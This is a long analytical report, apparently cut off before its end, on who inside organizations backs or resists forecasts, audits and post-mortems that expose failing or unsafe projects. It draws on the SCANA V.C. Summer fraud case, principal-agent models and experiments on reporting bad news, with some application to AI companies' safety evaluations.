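# Who inside organizations backs, and who resists, tools that reveal failing or unsafe AI projects

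## What the tools are and who might want them

Organizations use forecasts, audits, reviews and post-mortems to learn how their projects are going. Any of these is a failure-revealing tool if its result can show that a project is failing or unsafe. Such a result helps some people and hurts others, so support for the tools varies with a person's role. AI companies face the same problem when they test their own models for dangerous abilities and have to decide how to respond to the results.

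The V.C. Summer nuclear project in South Carolina is a well-documented example from another industry. SCANA, an electricity company, was building two reactors there with a state-owned partner, Santee Cooper. SCANA could collect $1.4 billion in federal tax credits only if both reactors were producing power by January 1, 2021. On April 28, 2015, SCANA's nuclear team wrote to Stephen Byrne, the executive who oversaw construction, that workers had finished less than 8% of the direct construction work in two years and would have to finish 84% in the next four and a half to meet the official dates. Two days later, Byrne told financial analysts that the company fully expected the reactors in June 2019 and June 2020. A colleague had asked how the team's memo could be consistent with SCANA's recent filing to its state regulator, and a member of the team answered, "This is more like a tale of two projects."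 SCANA abandoned the reactors in July 2017, after $9 billion had been spent.

These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2020), a court filing that accused SCANA, Byrne and the chief executive, Kevin Marsh, of fraud. A complaint gives one side's allegations, and the company settled with the commission. But both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced*. It also reports that a senior manager at Westinghouse, the main contractor, had failed to give SCANA truthful information.

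At SCANA, the bad news reached executives and directors but not people outside the company. An internal risk committee, with Marsh and Byrne present, concluded in March 2015 that the tax credits were at increased risk. In July 2016 Byrne told the board that the project was missing most of its milestones. Two days later he told analysts that nothing had changed the completion dates. In other organizations bad news stops earlier, because people who know it keep it to themselves (the mum effect) or decision-makers hear it and do nothing (the deaf effect).

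### Before, during and after

Forecasts, which are made before a project fails, include schedule projections, expert estimates and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so managers can read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 if a reactor is running by a given date trades at 10 cents, the traders put the chance at roughly 10%. V.C. Summer had no such market, but in April 2015 a Santee Cooper executive emailed Byrne a cruder forecast, a chart that extended the current pace of work. It showed that the project was about 15% complete and, at that pace, would be about 30% complete by July 2019.

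Audits and reviews happen while a project is running, and are usually done by people outside the team doing the work. In August 2015 SCANA hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess its reactor project. After about two months Bechtel reported that the first new reactor would be 18 to 26 months late and the other 24 to 36 months late, assuming that SCANA adopted its recommendations and construction sped up considerably. Bechtel's review also produced a forecast, so the families overlap, but tools are grouped here by when people use them. Safety evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and testing the safeguards against them, mostly belongs in this family too, though a test before release also serves as a forecast of harm.

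Post-mortems are written after something has gone wrong. Mews' *Reservations coming from channel managers are missing* (2025) is a short one, which the hotel-software company published after a mistaken change to its systems lost or delayed around 12,000 reservation messages. It explains what went wrong and what the company did about it. A company risks little by publishing a post-mortem like this, but it risks more by publishing one on a $9 billion loss. In SCANA's case, a detailed public account came from an agency that was suing the company.

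The timing of a tool's findings probably affects who wants it. A forecast arrives while there is still money to save, but it gives only probabilities, and a manager can always reply that the team will catch up. The facts are much harder to dispute by the time of a post-mortem, but the money is gone and much of what is left to settle is who was to blame.

### Undelivered and unsafe AI projects

An AI project can fail because the system does not do its job, costs more than it saves, or is not used. A project can also be unsafe, even though the system may work very well, be on schedule and be popular with customers. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists abilities that might make an advanced model dangerous, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and giving instructions for acquiring biological weapons.

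Tools that reveal failing projects are likely to attract different backers from tools that reveal unsafe ones. When a project fails to deliver, the organization that paid for it bears most of the loss, so finance staff, directors and investors have a reason to want early warning. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. No overspent budget would alert the finance department, which would see a test that delays a launch as a cost. Safety researchers, compliance staff, regulators and lawyers worried about liability seem likelier to back such tests. Evidence that finance chiefs support reviews of wasteful projects is therefore a poor guide to whether they would support a test that delays a profitable one.

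Projects also differ in who knows what before anyone uses a tool. Nobody at V.C. Summer needed Bechtel to see that the reactors were late, because the company's own staff had been saying so in memos for months. But Schuett points out that dangerous abilities can arise in an AI model unpredictably and go undetected. If a company drops its safety evaluations, employees may never have any evidence of those abilities to pass on.

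The distinction is imperfect. A company may hold back a dangerous model, which then counts as undelivered, and a bad enough accident would hurt investors as well as strangers. V.C. Summer is evidence only about delivery, because the complaint concerns lateness and cost and does not allege that the reactors were dangerous.

### The roles

The table lists the roles that matter for the rest of the discussion. The last column gives reasonable guesses about their motives, which the evidence may or may not support.

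| Role | Who belongs to it | What might move them |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Engineers, researchers and others who do the work | They often know first, and may pay for saying so |
| Project owner | The manager whose standing depends on the project's success | A bad result counts against them, unless it shifts the blame to someone else |
| Senior executives | The chief executive and the other top managers | They need the truth to direct money, but may have promised success in public |
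| Finance and planning | Those who set budgets and track spending | They gain when a tool stops waste, and less obviously when it prevents harm to outsiders |
| Legal counsel | The organization's lawyers | They want to catch violations early, and worry about written findings turning up in court |
| Risk and compliance | Specialists who monitor risks and rules | Finding problems is their job, but managers usually control their budget |
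| Internal audit | A team that checks the organization's controls and reports to the board | It has more protection from managers, and needs their cooperation |
| Board | The directors, who oversee management | They answer for failures, and depend on executives for much of what they know |
| Outsiders | Investors, customers, regulators, partners | They bear losses and can demand disclosure, which gives insiders a reason to hide things |

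One person can hold several of these roles. Marsh was SCANA's chief executive and chaired its board, and the SEC says his bonuses, like Byrne's, depended partly on oversight of the reactor project. That made both of them project owners in the sense used here. South Carolina law let SCANA raise its customers' rates to cover financing costs during construction, but the state could disallow the increases if it found that SCANA had managed the project imprudently. The rule was meant to protect customers, but it put the regulator in an awkward position because an honest report could cost the company a great deal of money.

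### The three lines model and the reporting line

Many organizations divide up work on risk according to the three lines model. Britain's financial regulator was already describing "three lines of defence" at many firms in 2003, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by the software company Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published the best-known version in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020, and issued a new text on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). The core structure has not changed, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

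The first line is the managers and staff who run the activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk or compliance who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent judgement of whether the arrangements for managing risk work, and takes no part in management decisions. In its 2020 text, the IIA describes the second line as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines".

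A reporting line is often drawn as a single stroke on an organization chart, but it bundles together several powers. For internal audit, the IIA's 2020 text wants the board to:

- hire and fire the head of the function;
- approve its plan of work and provide the resources for it;
- receive its reports directly;
- give its head free access to directors, including private sessions without managers in the room.

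The head of the function may still report to a senior manager on administrative matters, so two functions with the same reporting line on the organization chart can have quite different protection. A function has little independence if the board reads its reports but the chief executive sets its budget and can dismiss the person who writes them.

The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in late 2025. Some 72% said that their organization used the three lines model to divide roles between the second and third lines. Where the organization had a separate risk management function, it reported most often to a chief risk officer (35%), the chief executive (20%) or the finance chief (11%). Only 5% named the board and another 5% its audit committee. And 32% of respondents said that their head of internal audit also had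 some second-line duties, which makes it hard for internal audit to review those duties independently. These figures are self-reported, and they show where functions sit in an organization but not whether anyone listens to them.

Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, argues that the model's 2026 definition of the second line has become so broad that information security, finance and even production supervisors might fit it. He also asks what board decision the model would change. His objection is a good one for this report's purposes, because finance and legal counsel may turn out to be important backers or opponents, and the three lines hardly separate them from anyone else. The table therefore lists roles and omits the lines.

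Schuett points out that "internal audit" is ambiguous when applied to AI, because it can mean the specific function that reports to the board or, loosely, any audit an organization carries out on itself. When an AI company's researchers test their own model, that is internal audit only in the loose sense. Schuett wants AI developers to set up the function that reports to the board, but acknowledges that senior management can capture it.

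### Five ways of backing a tool

"Supporting" a review can mean at least five things: proposing it, paying for it, giving it information, acting on its results, and keeping it going when others would end it. Different people may do each of these, and an executive may do some and refuse the rest.

Management at first appeared to back Bechtel's review, for example. Byrne, a project owner, was among those who proposed it, telling Westinghouse in August 2014 that the reactors' owners wanted an independent check of the schedule. The check was aimed at the contractor, which helps explain his support. SCANA then hired Bechtel through its lawyers for $1 million, and Byrne met the reviewers during their work.

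Bechtel presented its findings, which included criticism of SCANA's own oversight, to Marsh, Byrne and other executives on October 22, 2015. Five days later SCANA announced a revised contract that moved the completion dates by about two months. Management can't cancel future rounds of a one-off review, but it can still hide the findings. According to the Lexington Chronicle's *SCANA execs hid facts, leading to federal charges*, the SEC alleged that Marsh tried to delay the final report and then had Bechtel send it to SCANA's attorney. The public saw the findings only after the state's governor forced Santee Cooper to hand them over.

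A reporting line mainly affects whether a function is funded and survives, because whoever controls its budget and its head's job can cut its funding or close it. The reporting line does much less to make a project team supply honest information, or to make anyone act on the tool's findings.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use economic theory to work out who would gain from a warning and who would rather not have one, given assumptions about pay and careers, but not to find out how often real organizations fit those assumptions. Experiments can show cause because the researcher assigns the roles or incentives, but the participants rarely have a career at stake. Company field data, such as trading records from an internal prediction market, come from actual projects with real money in them. These data tend to show who used a tool, but the decision to shut the tool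 down may have left no record.

Surveys can show how common an arrangement is, but they rely on people's descriptions of their own conduct. Case reports give the order of events and some of the motives. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), for instance, describes a cycle in some projects. Teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive still. A survey only of whether project teams resist audits would have missed the auditors' part in the cycle.

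Published cases probably make senior executives look worse than they are on average. SCANA's memos are public because the project collapsed and the government went to court. A company that commissions a harsh review, believes it and quietly cancels the project leaves no such public record.

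## What economic theory predicts about who wants bad news

Published cases are a skewed sample, so it helps to work out what people in each role stand to gain or lose from a warning before looking at what they have done. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has long advocated prediction markets, writes in *Fail Faster*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a failed project looks bad for its manager, who then wants to blame bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. That excuse fails if a record shows that somebody did foresee it, so managers try to prevent such records. Prediction markets are especially awkward for managers because, as Hanson argues in *Heads In The Sand* on the same blog, they create a clear public track record.

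The manager's superiors could insist on keeping a record. In Hanson's account they tend not to, because they too would have to answer for a failure and would prefer to blame it on bad luck. SCANA fits this pattern, since its chief executive was also a project owner.

Bosses can't silence warnings too openly, though, and they find it hard to suppress a signal that has become standard. Hanson's example is cost accounting. If no other firm kept cost accounts, a manager who proposed them would seem to be accusing colleagues of theft. Now that firms generally keep them, a manager who objected would seem to want to steal. Prediction markets are still rare, so proposing one suggests that a project has an unusual problem with honesty. If they became common, a manager who refused one would seem to be hiding something. On this account, a regulator or an industry standard could get prediction markets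 adopted where a lone manager couldn't, because nobody inside the firm would have to imply that colleagues were dishonest.

Hanson doesn't explain how cost accounting got past the early stage when it was seen as an insult. The account is also hard to test, because people protecting an excuse will not say so. Hanson has also tried to sell these markets, and so has some reason to prefer an explanation that blames the customer. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), Hanson reports that firms usually did not doubt that the forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but usually were not interested.

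### What a warning costs the project owner

An example with invented numbers shows how much the owner's interest can differ from the firm's. Finishing a project costs 10 million, and the project is worth 18 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Before anyone consults a tool, the chance of success is 0.6. A firm that finishes the project without consulting one can expect to gain 0.6 × 18 − 10 = 0.8 million.

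Now give the firm a tool that is right 80% of the time and reports before the firm has spent the 10 million. Across 100 such projects, the results would look like this:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gives the all-clear | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Tool gives a warning | 12 | 32 | 44 |

After a warning, the chance of success is 12 in 44, or about 27%. Finishing would cost 10 million for an expected return of 4.9 million, so the firm cancels. It finishes the other 56 projects, and 48 of them succeed. The expected gain per project is 0.48 × 18 − 0.56 × 10 = 3.04 million, which is 2.24 million more than without the tool.

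The owner values these outcomes differently. Suppose that a success is worth +1 to the owner, an unforeseen failure −0.5 and a cancellation −1. Without the tool, the owner expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. With it, the owner expects 0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.44 × 1 = 0. Of that loss of 0.4, 0.24 comes from the 12 projects that would have succeeded if the firm hadn't cancelled them, so an owner who complains that the tool kills good projects has some grounds. The other 0.16 comes from the 32 that would have failed anyway and now end in a cancellation instead of an excusable failure.

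The owner would accept the tool only if a cancellation cost them no more than about 0.09. If a cancellation costs *c*, the owner's expected payoff with the tool is 0.44 − 0.44*c*, which must be at least the original 0.4. The limit equals the expected loss from continuing a project after a warning, when a 27% chance of +1 and a 73% chance of −0.5 average about −0.09. Better accuracy would raise this limit, and with a perfect tool, which never raises a false alarm, the owner would accept a cancellation that cost as much as 0.5, the same as an unforeseen failure.

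Owners can have reason to resist the tool even if the firm never cancels a project, simply because the tool leaves a record of its warnings. Suppose the firm ignores every warning and finishes all 100 projects, but a failure after a warning lowers the owner's payoff by 1 because the owner no longer has an excuse. The owner then expects a payoff of 0.6 − 0.04 − 0.32 = 0.24, which is less than the 0.4 expected without the tool.

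### Paying people to report failure

An obvious remedy is to reward owners who admit that a project should stop. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what that would cost. In their principal-agent model, a firm (the principal) hires a project owner (the agent) but can't see how hard the owner works. The owner chooses high or low effort, privately learns the project's chance of success, and reports it to the firm, which then decides whether to cancel. Both care only about expected money, except that the owner also dislikes effort, and pay can't fall below a fixed minimum.

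The best contract pays a project's owner the most for a success, the minimum for a failure without a warning, and something in between for a cancellation. If the firm cancels every project whose chance of success is below a cutoff *z*, the bonus for a cancellation is *z* times the bonus for a success. With a cutoff of 0.3 and a success bonus of $100,000, the cancellation bonus is $30,000, so an owner whose project has less than a 30% chance of success can expect to earn more by reporting it.

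This bonus also rewards owners who never tried, and once the firm cancels a project, nobody learns how it would have turned out. The firm therefore has to raise the success bonus to keep people working. Suppose an idle owner's project is equally likely to have any chance of success between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/2. Hard work makes higher chances of success more likely, in proportion to their size, which raises the average to 2/3. Under Levitt and Snyder's formula, if the firm never cancels a project, the success bonus has to be 6 times the burden of the extra effort. If the firm cancels every project with less than an even chance of success, the success bonus has to be 12 times that burden, and the expected bonus payment rises from 4 times the burden to 8.5 times.

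For this reason Levitt and Snyder conclude that a firm should promise to let some losing projects run. In the example above, a project breaks even when its chance of success is 10/18, or about 56%. The firm would do better to commit to cancelling only below some lower figure. But once an owner has admitted to a 50% chance, the firm will be tempted to cancel after all. If it can't make its promise credible, it may lose more from reduced effort than it gains from the warnings, and so may prefer not to ask for them. *Why it Pays to Conceal* (Feess and Walzl, 2006) similarly finds that a principal with its own technology for detecting bad projects does not necessarily gain from the extra information. So even executives with no failure of their own to hide might prefer to have less information.

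In Levitt and Snyder's model, getting bad news costs the firm nothing extra if the firm acts on it without changing the project, for example by licensing an alternative technology as insurance. Levitt and Snyder also argue that independent auditors are valuable because they have no incentive to hide problems they did not cause. But an auditor who later discovers a mistake in an earlier audit has an incentive to hide it, and a manager may hire a consultant specifically to support the manager's position.

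### When the report goes through a supervisor

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the firm can compare a report with the project's outcome unless it cancels the project. In many jobs, the only check on a report is the boss's opinion of it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that rely on such subjective evaluation to motivate workers. Workers then have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion, and a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep them honest. Even if nobody dislikes bad news, workers in this model will report too little of it to an optimistic supervisor and may report too much to a gloomy one.

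The result depends on the contracts available. Ewerhart and Schmitz's reply, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract could make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. This weakens the claim that effort and truthful reporting must conflict, but a firm that bases bonuses on a manager's general impression has not written such a contract.

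Advice can also go wrong without a bonus at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants almost the same thing as the decision-maker but gives no weight to what the decision-maker could gain by rejecting every project. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser favours projects that look better on paper, even if another project would be better for both of them.

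A supervisor may also hide what a team is doing. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that led to a 1986 article, models a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The supervisor sees evidence about the agent's effort that the principal can't see. If the principal can observe every payment, a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to lie. But the agent can provide a reason by offering the supervisor hidden favours, which in practice are usually not money.

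Tirole gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the principal pays less when the engineer reports more faults, the engineer and the worker can both gain if the engineer reports fewer and they share the difference. In the extreme case where the principal sees only that the goods arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the principal would not hire an engineer. If the principal can observe something related to quality, supervision can still be worth paying for. As evidence of such alliances, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their employees.

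Long relationships make these alliances easier to sustain, and Tirole uses this to explain why organizations hire consultants and rotate officials. Bechtel's brief, critical review of V.C. Summer fits that explanation.

Later models changed the assumptions. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which others can verify. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a bargain in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. Requiring honest reports of test results would not prevent that bargain, because the supervisor would have no results to report.

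### Why top management might close a channel

Staff could avoid a compromised supervisor by going over the supervisor's head. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) offers an explanation for why top management might close that channel, based on how managers would respond if it were open. The more obvious explanation is that middle managers block such messages to protect themselves.

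In Friebel and Raith's 2001 version, a principal appoints a manager, who recruits and trains a worker. Each may be good or bad at the job. Wages are fixed, and the manager's job pays more than the worker's. After they complete a project together, a good worker under a bad manager can try to prove to the principal that she is better. The chance that her message gets through depends on how open the channel is. If it gets through, the principal fires the manager and promotes the worker. Otherwise, the manager keeps the job only if the project succeeded.

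A bad manager therefore has a reason to want weak staff. Suppose a bad manager's project succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 30% of the time with a bad one. If the good worker's message would get through a quarter of the time, the manager survives with that worker only 30% of the time (three-quarters of 40%), the same as with a bad worker. If messages get through more often than that, the manager is safer with a bad worker and will put effort into finding one. The principal has to weigh the chance of exposing bad managers against the harm they do by recruiting bad workers. Depending on the numbers, the best choice can be to leave the channel fully open, partly open or shut.

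Severance pay can ease the problem. If managers of successful projects lose nothing when they are fired, they no longer have a motive to hire badly, and open communication becomes the better choice, although the severance may cost more than it is worth. Friebel and Raith also predict more open communication where top management can monitor hiring closely, and less where managers earn far more than their subordinates.

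This model is only indirectly about failing projects, because the worker in it reports that she is better than her boss in order to win promotion. It applies to a tool that reveals failures to the extent that people read a warning about a project as a judgment of whoever runs it. A forecast that names no one might threaten a manager less than letting workers speak directly to the chief executive.

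All these models also assume that people know the bad news and choose what to do with it. In Bénabou's *Groupthink*, by contrast, people dislike expecting a bad future and can persuade themselves that it won't happen. This denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for everyone else, because the others then have a grimmer reality to face. An owner and the owner's superiors might therefore be sincere when they reject a warning.

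### Traders who can change the outcome

Some employees who trade in a company's prediction market can affect whether the project they are betting on succeeds, even though the market rewards whoever turns out to be right and so seems to bypass supervisors. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on a yes-or-no event, such as whether a project will finish on time. Traders are risk-averse, start with different beliefs and hold some private information. Each can also raise or lower the odds of success, at a cost that rises increasingly steeply with the size of the change.

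One proof shows that a trader who bets on success will always work to bring it about, and one who bets against it will always work to prevent it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides partly cancel out, though rarely exactly. If both traders are equally cautious, the optimist works harder when the price is below 50 cents and the pessimist works harder when it is above.

A trader's incentive to influence a project's outcome grows with the gap between their belief and the market price. If the price is 30 cents, an optimist who puts the chance of success at 50% has a gap of 20 points, while a pessimist who puts it at about 15.5% has a gap of 14.5. The optimist therefore has more incentive to help the project than the pessimist has to harm it, and the market raises the project's chances as well as measuring them. But someone who expects a project to fail can earn money by helping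 it fail, which gives the project's owner a respectable reason to object to the market.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assumed for simplicity that traders ignore their own effect on the price, and they did not measure how much manipulation happens in practice. They also left open whether a firm is better off overall with the market. The risk of manipulation should be low when the stakes are small compared with a salary, and when no single trader has much influence on the outcome.

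### Predictions for each role

The table applies the models to the roles. No model covers every row, so some entries are extrapolations.

| Role | Prediction | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | They back tools that carry their views upward | A supervisor who disagrees with them also rates their work |
| Project owner | Resists tools aimed at the owner's project, but may welcome one aimed at a contractor | Cancellation costs little, the tool is very accurate, or refusing it looks suspicious |
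| Middle managers | They resist, because they share the blame and lose private information | Top management insists |
| Chief executive | Backs tools on other people's projects and hesitates over personal ones | Warnings would sap effort, or the firm can't promise restraint |
| Risk staff close to a team | They keep the tool but soften its findings, or look less often | Others can verify the evidence, or staff rotate |
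| Internal audit and outside reviewers | They report problems freely | The problem exposes their own earlier mistake |
| Finance staff and directors | They gain from warnings and have little to lose | They approved the project themselves |

*Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) argues that managers guard private information because it gives them an advantage over their peers, and that a market would spread it. Hanson reports that front-line employees and top managers were most interested in prediction markets, and that middle managers were less enthusiastic. He concludes that the markets need high-level support, but he also thinks a chief executive might sensibly let other firms make the early mistakes, or might be a poor fit for the kind of firm the markets would create. His account of who was interested is an advocate's impression that helped shape the theory, so it can't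 also serve as an independent test of it. None of the models includes lawyers among the people who might back or resist these tools.

The predictions for the top of the firm also depend on who pays for a failure. In Levitt and Snyder's model, and in the example of the warning tool, the firm pays. Suppose instead that the product always earns its 18 million but has a 40% chance of harming outsiders who can't make the firm pay. Without the tool, the firm earns a certain 8 million per project. With the tool, if it cancels after every warning, it earns 0.56 × 8 = 4.48 million. The chief executive, the finance staff and the shareholders then have the same financial reason as the owner to do without the tool.

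### Is the tool worth its cost?

Much of this reasoning assumes that the warning is worth having. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a report by the forecasting group Samotsvety, objects that information has very little value unless it changes a decision, and that it may cost more to acquire than it is worth. If so, a firm could turn down a prediction market even if nobody there had anything to hide.

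In the worked example, the tool was worth 2.24 million to the firm, so the firm should refuse it at a price of 3 million. If success were worth 40 million instead of 18 million, even a project with a warning would have an expected return of 10.9 million, more than the 10 million it costs to finish. The firm would never cancel, so the tool would be worth nothing. The tool is also worth less if the firm already gets useful information from other sources. If the project team's ordinary reports are right 75% of the time, they give the firm an expected gain of 2.6 million, and replacing them with the tool adds only 0.44 million. Staff time spent running the tool, trading or answering reviewers' questions could use up that added gain.

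There are other innocent reasons for refusing. *What is failure?* (2007), a Marginal Revolution blog post replying to Hanson, suggests that firms exist to build consensus and morale, not to forecast the truth. A single refusal therefore reveals little about motive, but the pattern of refusals might reveal more. If cost is the main reason, finance staff should be as unenthusiastic about the tool as project owners, and interest should rise where more money is at stake or existing reports are poor. If self-protection is the main reason, most opposition should come from people whose projects the tool would cover, and they should object even when it is cheap and accurate.

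## Experiments on staying silent and refusing to listen

Researchers have tested whether factors such as who caused a fault and whether the boss welcomes criticism affect people's willingness to report a problem or heed a warning. Most experiments on failing projects are role-plays about software. Participants read a page or two about a project in trouble, imagine holding a particular job on it, and rate how likely they would be to tell the boss or to carry on with the project.

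Psychologists studied the mum effect long before anyone applied the idea to software. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, credits Rosen and Tesser with naming it in 1970, after a laboratory experiment in which people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Tesser and Rosen later suggested that people might keep quiet because they worry about themselves, feel for the person who will hear the news, or live by customs that discourage sharing bad news. The economic models deal mainly with the first of these reasons, so they may not explain some of the silence in real organizations.

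### From noticing a problem to reporting it

Software researchers borrowed a three-step model from studies of whistle-blowing. A person who knows about a problem judges whether it should be reported, then whether they are responsible for reporting it, and then decides whether to do so. Someone can believe the boss should know and still leave it to a colleague to report the problem.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested a model of this kind. They varied how much damage the participant's silence would cause and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen on the project, and they looked separately at reporting inside and outside the organization. According to Park, their model explained 24% of the variation in participants' willingness to report.

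Fifteen years later, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. They confirmed that people who think bad news ought to be reported feel more responsible for reporting it, but only for reporting inside the organization. They did not confirm two other links. Participants who thought the project riskier were not reliably more likely to think its status ought to be reported, and perceived wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt.

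In the original study, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals and the laws that followed them may have made people more sensitive to these situations. That could explain why wrongdoing no longer had the expected effect, but it does not obviously explain why feeling responsible would make people more reluctant to report. Park's later experiments found the original, more intuitive link, so the reversal may be a fluke or may depend on the scenario. Until someone settles this, it is risky to assume that telling staff they have a duty to report will make them do it.

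People may also tell one person about a problem and go no further. Sajeev and Crnkovic (2012), in *Will They Report It?*, ran a similar test on postgraduate software students, 70% of whom had worked before. The students were very likely to tell their immediate supervisor but undecided about taking the matter further. In many companies the immediate supervisor is the project owner or answers to them, so the news could easily stop there.

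### The manager's reaction

In *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), Park and Keil studied how the organization contributes to silence. The details here come from the earlier version in Park's dissertation. Each participant played a software developer in Atlanta who finds a small bug in a module made by a contractor in India and won't see the project manager, who is in Seattle, for another month. Park recruited 310 students and dropped those who left the questionnaire incomplete or failed a check on whether they had absorbed the scenario. The remaining 250 had an average age of 24 and about four years of work experience.

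The scenario came in eight versions, which combined two descriptions of the manager, two of the company's structure and two of its top managers. Park then asked participants whether speaking up would be worth the effort, whether it could endanger their careers, and whether management would react well. Together, the answers measured what Park calls a "climate of silence". The table shows how strongly each description affected that climate, on a scale where 0 means no effect.

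| What varied | The version meant to discourage reporting | Effect on climate of silence | Implied fall in willingness to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's behaviour | The manager reacts badly to bad news and never asks for it | 0.48 | 0.64 standard deviations |
| Top managers' backgrounds | They differ from the participant in ethnicity, age and gender | 0.18 | 0.24 standard deviations |
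| The company's structure | Decisions are centralized and staff have no formal way to send criticism upward | 0.14 | 0.19 standard deviations |

The last column is calculated by multiplying Park's coefficients along each route from the description to willingness, assuming that half the participants read each version. On these figures, a hostile manager reduces willingness more than three times as much as a poor structure does. A company that sets up a formal reporting channel but leaves a hostile manager in charge should therefore expect only a small improvement.

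The evidence for the second half of that chain is weaker. Park randomly assigned the descriptions, but measured participants' sense of the climate and their willingness to report on the same questionnaire. Participants who had just written that management would react badly may have felt obliged to answer later questions consistently. Park ran a statistical check for this kind of bias and found little, but such a check can't show that the climate caused the unwillingness to report. Park also varied centralization and the lack of formal channels together, so the experiment can't show how much the channels matter alone. The channels in the scenario also work only if someone volunteers information, whereas an audit or a test can find a problem that nobody has volunteered.

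Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear of the manager. Maryland Smith Research (2019), a business school's news service, describes three studies by Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala of the "voice bystander effect", in which each employee becomes less willing to raise a problem when several know about it. One study was an experiment with 163 undergraduates, and another used 440 working adults. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would help. A problem that everyone on a team knows about may therefore be less likely to reach senior managers than one that a single engineer has noticed, which is a good reason to make someone responsible for reporting problems.

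### Blame and deadlines

A role-play experiment in the United States and South Korea gives some support to the prediction that people accept bad news more easily if somebody else caused it. Researchers gave some participants a chance to shift the blame. Without that chance, the Americans and Koreans did not differ significantly in their willingness to report. Having it had a significant effect on the Americans but not on the Koreans. This does not prove that it affected the two groups differently, because the effect on the Koreans may have been real but too small for the experiment to detect. The American result fits Byrne's support for a review aimed at SCANA's contractor.

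In an experiment that Park, Im and Keil describe in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, participants found serious defects in a program due in either one month or twelve. The faulty code was either an outside supplier's responsibility or the participant's own. Both the time left and responsibility for the code affected the decision to report. Participants who saw the matter as more urgent were more willing to report it, although the correlation was modest (0.23). If real employees behave the same way, they will wait longest to report the problems they find early, when a warning is most useful. The experiment somewhat overstates the effect of time, because participants with twelve months left also read that there was little risk of delay, so they had less bad news to report.

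### Auditors whose warnings went nowhere

Staff who speak up still need somebody to act. In *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) reports telephone interviews with 42 information-systems auditors, about 30 of whom discussed whistle-blowing. The 42 were drawn from 75 auditors who had answered an earlier survey and agreed to a follow-up, and each chose one project to talk about. In an earlier survey, auditors had mostly agreed that detecting and reporting runaway projects was part of their role (an average of 4.13 out of 5), but in the interviews many described keeping quiet. Keil later developed the material with Daniel Robey.

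One junior auditor thought telling an executive vice-president to cancel a favourite project would be "career suicide". Another had blown the whistle before and lost the job, and with a house and a family would not risk it again. A third said auditors who report to the person running the project would probably say nothing.

Others did report problems, but managers often did nothing. Executives at one company discounted a warning because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager were all giving them more optimistic reports. An auditor who had kept taking reports to higher levels was invited to lunch, thanked, and told that the company no longer needed him. Outside consultants had more leverage. One team told the chief information officer and the finance chief that it would walk out unless the project changed.

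The interviews also include a success, in which an audit manager warned that a new system could crash the company's core business and took the case to the board, which cancelled the project. The auditor credited support from executives and the audit director, and the audit team's habit of acting as "a team player instead of a policeman". When a project manager was struggling with a deadline imposed by the chief information officer, the auditors offered to be "the ugly people" and deliver the bad news themselves. An offer like this lets a project manager get the truth out without having to say it, so an audit can win support from someone the theory expects to resist.

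All of this comes from auditors, who had reason to remember their warnings as sound and their managers as stubborn.

### Not hearing, ignoring and overruling

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, describes a role-play that tested the deaf effect. Participants were willing to pull back from a failing project when they thought the warning was relevant. Their view of its relevance depended on the credibility and gender of the person who gave it.

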